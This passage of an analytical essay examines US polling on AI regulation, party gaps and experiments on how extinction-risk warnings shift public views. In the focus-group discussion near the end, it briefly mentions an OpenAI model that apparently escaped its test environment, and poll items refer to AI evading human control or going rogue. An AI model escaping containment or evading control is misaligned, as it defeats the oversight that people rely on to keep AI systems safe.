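In the Annenberg survey, majorities across the political spectrum wanted more AI regulation, but the parties were still 24 points apart, at 77% and 53%. Press accounts stressed the agreement. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the analyst Shawn Patterson Jr., citing these majorities, said that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* went further, saying that Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view "in roughly equal measure" and that the party gap, usually 65 to 76 points, "shrinks to almost nothing" on AI regulation, although the same article gives the 77% and 53% figures.

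The range of 65 to 76 points comes from a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap among the eight issues tested, and 24% of people said the two would have done about the same, more than on any other issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reasonably took this as a sign that AI was less polarized than immigration or inflation. Neither question's results support calling the gap "almost nothing".

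Both parties can have majorities in favor of a law and still be far apart. If 51% of one party and everybody in the other support it, the gap is 49 points. The gap can also be tiny when neither party has a majority. In Annenberg's summer wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, while 20% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans gave another answer and a few Republicans were unsure. A Republican politician who votes for new rules could therefore disappoint a much larger share of supporters than a Democratic one could.

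Opposition to data centres shows that a majority of both parties can come to oppose something while the gap between them changes little. The share of Republicans opposed rose from 39% in spring to 54% by summer. Journalists could have reported a partisan divide in spring and bipartisan opposition in summer, though the gap had narrowed only from 18 points to 15.

A single national figure is even less useful for measuring the gap. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held this view in an AP-NORC poll, but that figure could come from parties with similar views or very different ones.

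The choice of question can even change which party looks keener on regulation. While Annenberg's first wave was still in the field, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, a gap of −5 points. Whether people favour regulation is mainly a question about AI, but whether the government has done too little is partly a question about the government, which Republicans had a reason to defend in 2026. Answers to Pew's questions about confidence suggest that this accounts for a good part of the 22 points. Nobody asked Annenberg's or Quinnipiac's question in the same words under Biden, so the size of that part is unknown.

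### What the trends can show about extinction warnings

None of these surveys randomly chose who would hear a warning, so a change in the gap reflects everything that happened between two waves:

Change in party gap = polarizing effects of all events + effect of people switching party + sampling error

Extinction warnings are at most one of the events that may have moved the gap between 2023 and 2026. Others include the spread of chatbots, a change of president and a run of news about jobs. Tech Brew (2025) also mentioned reports of suicides and psychosis among chatbot users, and growing friction between populist Republicans and the party's AI boosters in Silicon Valley.

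Pew's poll results are consistent both with warnings having polarized the public and with their having had no polarizing effect. Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Warnings could have raised concern by 5 points in both parties, with a Republican administration friendly to the AI industry then lowering it by 14 points among its own supporters. In that case, the warnings would have had no polarizing effect. Alternatively, warnings could have been the only influence, raising Democrats' concern by 5 points and lowering Republicans' by 9. That would be backlash, with a polarizing effect of +14 points.

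Between April 2025 and March 2026, Republicans became more likely to expect harm and job losses from AI. This makes it less likely that warnings steadily pushed them away from worry, since their concern should then have kept falling as warnings spread. But worry about jobs could have hidden a reaction against talk of extinction.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is better evidence because it is only about extinction. Over three years of warnings, from 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives.

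## Shared worry, different remedies

In a late September 2026 poll, about eight in ten American adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreeing (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and the parties also disagreed about how much weight the government should give to competing with other countries and limiting environmental harm.

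AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. With a sample that size, the 22-point gap between the parties on speed is far too large to be chance. The national figure of 64% that Scripps News reported combines these differing party results.

*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, shows that about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Most also gave high priority to economic growth and the environment, about half to innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress the economy and competition, and less likely to stress the environment.

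Almost anyone can support human control of AI, because the goal doesn't require them to give anything up. People who say AI is moving too fast are at least hinting that someone should slow it down. President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown because of China, so some Republicans may also have been following his lead on how fast AI should move.

Agreement on human control doesn't show that people had extinction in mind either. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the *Terminator* films.

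Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### The price of slowing down

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split, however, on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep the country's lead over rivals such as China.

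The two results don't establish that many Americans would rather risk extinction than lose to China. In one, 63% saw a real possibility of destruction. If, for illustration, 45% rejected a slowdown, the overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from 8% to 45% of the public. At the low end, the two groups would be mostly different people.

Other pollsters have found far more support for caution. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Only 9% favoured developing AI as quickly as possible. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on American technological competitiveness and had no obvious reason to want this result.

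Fox News gave 1,001 registered voters a similar choice in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want speed, but most Republicans still chose caution.

The polls tied caution to different tradeoffs. Gallup's respondents had to accept slower development, but the question didn't mention a rival. Fox mentioned China, but only as a reason for speed, so a voter could choose caution without agreeing to lose the race. Politico's respondents had to accept that the country might fall behind.

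That cannot be the whole explanation, because Change Research, a polling firm, also told voters about the possible downside. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead, and a majority still wanted the rules, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. "Stricter rules" may sound milder than "slow down", since companies can obey rules and keep working. Politico also polled five months later, during a public argument about slowing AI development. Either the wording or the timing could account for the split.

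In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The group said the threat of China leading in AI could weaken that support, though rapid development remained a minority position.

How much people care about the United States leading in AI depends on which other priorities they weigh it against. RAND interprets the results in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* as public agreement that winning the race should be a top national priority. But AP-NORC's respondents rated competition with China well below human control and protecting workers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI,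 including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Age made a bigger difference than party, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

### Acting together or alone

A government that worries about falling behind can try to persuade its rivals to slow down too. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, and they split 51% to 49% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and independents were evenly divided.

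The same voters had also chosen between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation as the priority for regulation, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest. The party gap was 6 points on this question and about 20 points on whether to work with foreign governments. The sample and date can't explain why the gaps differ, because they were the same for both questions.

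Fox offered only two choices, which probably made Republicans look more isolationist than they are. Gallup let people choose between a broad coalition of friendly countries, a smaller group of close allies and working independently. Only 19% of Republicans chose to work independently, although they were less likely than Democrats to want the broad coalition (30% to 58%). The comparison is loose because Gallup asked about developing AI rather than regulating it. Even so, a treaty among close allies might attract many of the Republicans who told Fox they would rather act alone.

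Part of the gap may reflect which party is in power, as may the partisan split over regulators in Pew's 2025 survey. Tech Brew reported that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats in that survey trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats' enthusiasm for foreign partners could therefore fade under a Democratic president.

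### Proposals that win over both parties

Some remedies attract large majorities of both parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. The Institute, which campaigns for regulation, wrote the questions itself and surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June.

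The off switch appeared in one of three statements about human control that voters could agree or disagree with. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, which probably raised support for all three. None of the statements presented a trade-off, and voters didn't have to decide who would control the switch or whether to insist on one if China did not.

Another of the statements, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, drew agreement from 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Taken literally, this would stop the leading companies' most ambitious work until they solved the problem, which is more drastic than the slowdown that split Politico's respondents three months later. People seem to accept a halt in principle but hesitate once someone mentions who might overtake them.

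The Institute also tested how much its wording mattered, by asking about federal oversight in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
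| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Support ranged from 59% to 78%. It was highest when the only alternative was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. In that question, the standards option said the rules would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. The Institute says its questions pair each option with its strongest objection, but this overstates how balanced that question was. A critic of regulation could probably write a question that drew less than 59% support, so 19 points is better treated as a minimum for the effect of wording. Gallup and Fox also found majority support for some kind of oversight, so that finding does not depend on this pollster.

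Voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's (66% to 21%), but preferred the ban to no regulation (63% to 17%). Opposition to a local data centre also depended on the alternative. In one question, 57% preferred a ban to a data centre whose AI had no special rules. When the data centre came with safety rules and worker retraining, 38% wanted the ban and 47% accepted it. The Institute also reports that more than 70% of voters in each party accept a data centre with such rules, but that result must come from a third question, in which the only other choice was a data centre without them.

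The Institute calls party differences on its proposals "negligible". With 339 Republicans in the sample, and presumably a similar number of Democrats, chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than roughly 7 to 10 points. The small gaps are therefore also compatible with real differences of several points. Among the larger gaps, Republicans were more supportive of export controls (72% to 61%), national-security testing (65% to 56%) and cybersecurity requirements (71% to 65%), while Democrats were more supportive of government-led standards (67% to 61%) and coordination with allies (55% to 49%).

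The clearest example is mandatory safety testing before release, which 72% of each party supported. When the Institute described the testing as a matter of national security, support was 9 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. A gap of that size is close to the limit of what chance could produce, so the evidence for a partisan difference is only suggestive.

The results by age are another reason for caution about this sample. The Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. AP-NORC, which recruits at random, instead found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Pew, which also recruits at random, found a lot of worry among the young in a survey conducted in the same month as the Institute's.

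### States, companies and candidates

The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about remedies that conservatives might like (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Many of the respondents lived in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. The group also had a stake in the answers because, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, it has campaigned against federal preemption, a law that would block states from regulating AI.

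Holding companies liable for damage was popular in both camps. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. When asked which harms should bring major fines, 69% chose an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant, almost the same share as chose a chatbot talking a depressed teenager into suicide (70%) or giving instructions to a terrorist (70%). Of these harms, the rogue system is closest to the scenarios in extinction warnings. Liability needs no new agency or foreign partner, which may be why it avoids the disagreements that the other polls found.

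Public opinion is less clear on who should write the rules. Toscano and Stone found that 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of people overall, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government. Many people probably want national rules but would let their state act until those rules exist.

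Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on whether a candidate's position would affect votes. Each person read about one hypothetical candidate for Congress, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican and as supporting liability for harms to children, limits on state regulation, or faster permits for power plants that serve data centres. They then said whether that combination would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

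Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Democrats opposed candidates who supported preemption or faster permits, while Republicans nationally were close to neutral on both. Republicans in the 17 states where Trump did best disliked Republican candidates who supported preemption, but Republicans in the states where he did worst liked them.

That last contrast is intriguing but uncertain. Three positions, two candidate parties, two groups of voters and three groups of states make 36 combinations, which would average about 170 people each if everyone fell into one of them. Some striking differences will appear by chance among so many small groups. Toscano and Stone also admit that people's accounts of how they would shift their vote should be treated with caution.

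### Do people apply their party's existing views?

People in both parties may share the fear but choose remedies based on their party's existing views on government, business and China. That would explain many of these results. If so, the parties should differ little about the danger and more about the solutions, and the solutions that divide them should be ones they disagreed about before anyone linked them to AI.

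The earliest evidence comes from politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The officials gave their views on how AI would affect their communities and the country by 2050, and then on whether various policies would be beneficial. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about surveillance, jobs and the chance of a great-power war, but Republicans were modestly more pessimistic about health and quality of life.

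Democrats and Republicans were much further apart on policy. Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the estimated gap between the two parties is twice their coefficient for party. The table shows this gap on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Policy | How much more Democrats supported it |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
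| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
| Wage subsidies for falling wages | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
| Stricter rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.8 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.7 |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Retraining for people who lose jobs to automation | 0.6 |
| Stricter data privacy rules | No significant difference |

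The parties differ most on taxes and welfare, which they were fighting over long before AI. They differ less on rules for AI itself, and there is no clear gap on privacy. This is what the explanation predicts, but the evidence comes from local politicians, who know their party's positions better than most voters do. The gap on regulation also changed between the two surveys. Support rose in both parties, and it rose enough among Republicans that a majority of them backed regulation by 2023.

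The evidence from ordinary people is less clear-cut. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal stressed safety or innovation, relied on government or companies, and was national or international. The researchers combined these features at random so they could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

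People who placed themselves on the left and on the right had similar preferences on all three features. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulation in general. But the more risk people saw in AI, the more they preferred safety to innovation. People who favoured international cooperation in general also preferred international rules for AI, which fits the idea that existing views shape which remedy people prefer. Americans as a group had no clear preference between national and international rules, much like the voters in the Fox poll.

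Party may still matter in the United States despite this result. Lundgren and Tallberg tested ideology across all seven countries together, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China, Brazil and America, so an American divide could easily disappear in the average.

The American polls show which existing views carry over to AI. A negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

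| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer developing AI with a broad coalition of friendly countries | Vigers and Lall | 58% | 30% | +28 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | 88% | 79% | +9 |
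| Regulation should put the public interest before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| Government rather than companies should lead on standards | AI Policy Institute | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| Guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | +5 |
| Restrict exports of AI to adversaries | AI Policy Institute | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| Extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% | −20 |

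People's views on China and foreign cooperation clearly carry over to their views on AI policy. Judging by AP-NORC's poll, so do their views on the environment, but their views on government and business hardly seem to. Despite their party's long record of opposing regulation, 61% of Republicans preferred standards led by the government to standards led by companies. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats gave priority to innovation.

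The claim that the fear is shared is the weakest part of the explanation. Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on whether AI is developing too fast, about as much as they did on cooperation with other countries. By September 2026, liberals were also 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending the human race. Some Republicans may resist a slowdown simply because they see less danger, and Lundgren and Tallberg's result on perceived risk gives some support to this.

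Polls that report each question by party cannot show whether Trump and Harris voters disagree about remedies because of their other views or because they disagree about the size of the danger. A better test would compare them only among people who see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, such as the 63% in Politico's poll. If these Trump voters are still much less willing to slow down AI, other views explain the difference, despite the shared fear. If the difference mostly disappears, the disagreement about remedies is largely about the size of the danger.

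## What reading about extinction risk does to people's views

If Democrats and Republicans disagree about slowing AI partly because they disagree about how dangerous it is, a warning that changes people's sense of the danger might also change which remedies they accept. Researchers have tested warnings ranging from one sentence to an hour-long event, and most of the longer ones made people see AI as somewhat more dangerous. The evidence is much weaker on whether warnings move Democrats and Republicans by different amounts, because few researchers have compared the two groups and their samples were too small to show a modest difference.

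### One sentence

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The researchers gave 1,936 American adults from a probability-based panel a short definition of AI. Some people also read a warning that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers call the Pandora's box frame. Others read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The rest read both sentences or neither. The researchers then asked everyone about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive).

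Average support was 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the sentence about progress and 2.50 after neither. Support differed significantly between the warning and progress groups, but neither group differed significantly from the people who read neither sentence. With about 480 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.17 or more, so the warning may well have had a small effect. The warning also mentioned both the end of humanity and disrupted lives, so even a clear result would not have shown which of them worried people.

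Some participants also saw pictures, either of Siri and Alexa or of a Terminator robot and the villain of an Avengers film. Bingaman and colleagues note that the media often illustrate AI with menacing film characters. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. But support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film characters with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and Alexa and read about progress. These figures are rough because each combination had only about 120 people. Obozintsev had earlier tested the same two frames on students. An article containing both made the students feel more positive about AI, but the frames had no other discernible effect.

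### Five headlines

In their 2024 experiments, Hoes and Gilardi used a stronger warning, five headlines with their opening text, and asked participants directly about catastrophe. They ran Study 1 in February with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose ones to fit the results.

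In Study 1, people rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. This question is hard to answer for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe but probably won't, and the researchers came to suspect that it combined different judgements. So in Study 2 they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

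The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with no headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would have P values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck even if all were false. The adjusted P value allows for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
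|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
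| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The best-supported result is that the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. That is about 6% of the scale's range, close to the roughly five percentage points that Coppock considers usual for a political article or advert.

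On the ten-point version of the question, the effect was only about 3% of the scale, and after adjustment it could easily be due to chance. The true effect may be smaller than the five-point results suggest. The article's text gives no comparable figure for how likely people thought a catastrophe was within ten years. That figure would be more useful, because people can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one.

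Whichever headlines they read, people rated AI as less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and they thought a catastrophe less likely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the public is much more concerned about present harms. Other evidence supports this conclusion. For example, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction ranked lowest among message themes in every demographic group. But the ratings are weak evidence of which harms concern people more. Biased decisions and misinformation already exist, so anyone who follows the news should rate them as more likely than human extinction, however much they fear extinction.

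People also rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, but I doubt they meant that losing a job to AI would be as bad as everyone dying.

 A scale that stops at 10 leaves little room for a catastrophe above a harm that people already consider serious.

### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test what they call the distraction hypothesis, that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats this hypothesis as one of the three most popular arguments outside academic writing against the existential risk debate. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 for focusing on real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". The same year, *Nature* published an editorial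 titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In six of the seven comparisons in the table, people who had just read about extinction rated present harms higher than people who had read nothing, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance, and only the one in Study 1 remained significant after adjustment. Still, a warning about one danger of AI seems more likely to make people a little warier of AI in general than to make them forget the other dangers.

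The exception is Study 2, in which the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In Study 3 the rating rose by 0.11 instead, and the P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed, or the fall may have been due to chance.

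In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. "Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because ratings are a weak test of whether one risk distracts from another. A person can give both dangers a 9, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the main article does not report effects on the rankings.

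Critics who worry about distraction are often more concerned with institutions than with individual readers. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they consider it an open question whether institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention are affected. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction risk in her annual speech to the European Parliament. A survey of newspaper readers cannot show whether that took effort away from work on biased algorithms.

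After the article appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the distraction argument, which he had once made, was wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the institutional version had held up either, because campaigners on present harms and on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

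### From worry to policy

People who come to see AI as more dangerous do not necessarily want the government to do more about it. Hoes and Gilardi asked people about a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, about their support for AI policies, but the main article does not report results for either.

In another experiment, in May 2024, reading about AI's risks did increase support for regulation. About 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some of them also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its risks or its benefits. The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It raised the importance they attached to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points and did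 not significantly change views on regulation.

The article changed people's view of AI about four times as much as their view of regulation. Many probably wanted regulation already, which left less room for a rise. The article was about harms such as surveillance and worse schooling, so the result is only indirect evidence about extinction warnings. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read and lost nobody this way. The groups were therefore no longer strictly comparable, and some of the apparent effect may come from the loss of impatient readers.

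### How long it lasts

Hoes and Gilardi measured views right after people read the headlines. If the effect faded as quickly as those in Coppock's experiments, a rise of 0.25 points would shrink to about 0.1 within ten days.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political statements about AI have a lasting effect on people's views. In October and November 2024, they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either nothing or a statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. A statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the researchers found no differences between the groups.

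This doesn't prove that the effect had disappeared. With roughly 750 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups was about 2.5 points. If the effect had shrunk as much as Coppock's did, it would have been 2 or 3 points, and the follow-up would probably have missed it. Donald Trump had also won an election in the meantime, and the German government had collapsed. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a single message about AI has a large and lasting effect.

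### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a much longer warning, given at an event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 54 gave the same answer before and after, 29 gave a higher one afterward, and 6 gave a lower one.

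The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the argument, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and 2 lowered it. This may mean that a warning has most of its effect the first time people hear it. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might decide they hadn't known much before.

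Kestin and Soares could have created a control group with little extra effort by randomly choosing half the audience to answer the questions before the talk and the other half to answer afterwards. The difference between the two groups' answers would have estimated the talk's effect on the people in the room. As it was, 40 people answered only the first survey, and any of them who left unpersuaded are missing from the results.

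Even a perfect experiment in that room would have been weak evidence about the public, because nearly everyone there already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence before Soares spoke. The talk mostly strengthened that agreement, with the share who agreed strongly rising from 73% to 85%. Ten earlier surveys, each of 50 people, measured respondents' estimates of the risk before and after they saw media items about AI and extinction. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about as many points as at Harvard but from a much lower start. Kestin and Soares did not ask about party, so their survey cannot show whether the event moved Democrats and Republicans differently.

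### Whether liberals and conservatives react differently

Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but the main article gives no effects by party or ideology. Their data are public, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison, though they could detect only a large difference.

In Study 3, about 1,200 people read the extinction headlines and about 1,200 read nothing. On the five-point question about present harms, an effect of 0.12 with a P value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 0.052. If each group were half liberal and half conservative, the standard error of the polarizing effect would be twice as large. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error, so:

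Smallest polarizing effect the study could reliably detect = 2.8 × 2 × 0.052 ≈ 0.29

If answers about catastrophe vary as much as answers about present harms, the study could reliably detect a difference between liberals' and conservatives' reactions only if it were larger than the average effect of 0.25. It would probably detect the difference if the headlines raised liberals' ratings by 0.40 and conservatives' by 0.10. If the rises were 0.30 and 0.20, it would have only about a one in six chance of doing so. With a third of the sample in the political middle, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.35. On a yes/no question with evenly split opinion, 1,200 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between the two sides' reactions.

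To reliably detect a difference half the size of the average effect, a study would need nearly 13,000 liberals and conservatives in the extinction and control groups alone, which is more people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three studies.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August, in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. The firm concluded that one sequence of messages worked with all of them. It started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. Because catastrophe came last, it is unclear how much it contributed to the appeal. Focus groups are also small, and these had no control group.

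Battiston and colleagues did randomise who read their statements, which were about jobs rather than extinction, and found no significant difference in the effects by political ideology. But despite its size, their experiment was also likely to detect such a difference only if the effects on the left and the right differed by about 7 points, which is as large as the pessimistic statement's whole effect on support for intervention.

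The gloomy statement did affect optimists and pessimists differently. It made people more likely to mention job losses as a reason for politicians to act, and most of that rise came from people who had been optimistic about AI and jobs. People who were already worried had less room to become more worried. If extinction warnings work the same way, they should now raise concern more among conservatives, who are less worried, than among liberals, and so narrow the gap between them. But almost all the rise in concern on YouGov's repeated question came from liberals. Extinction warnings may work differently from warnings about jobs, liberals may have heard more of them, or something else may have made liberals more worried.

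## Whether frightening messages backfire

An extinction warning that worried Democrats and irritated Republicans would divide the parties, even if it raised worry on average. Researchers have argued about whether frightening messages backfire in health campaigns since at least 1953. That year, Janis and Feshbach described how people defend themselves against such messages by no longer paying attention, becoming hostile to the communicator, or avoiding or playing down the threat (summarised in *Appeal to fear in health care*). Health organisations still disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

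### Four ways a warning can fail

People who hear a warning may resent the pressure, disbelieve the claim, feel helpless or distrust whoever delivers it.

Reactance is psychologists' term for resentment of pressure. People who feel that a campaigner is taking a choice away from them may move in the opposite direction to defend it, whatever they think of the facts. Researchers can measure reactance directly with survey questions. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of political campaigning by AI systems, 1,800 Americans rated statements such as "The outreach threatened my freedom to choose" on a seven-point scale.

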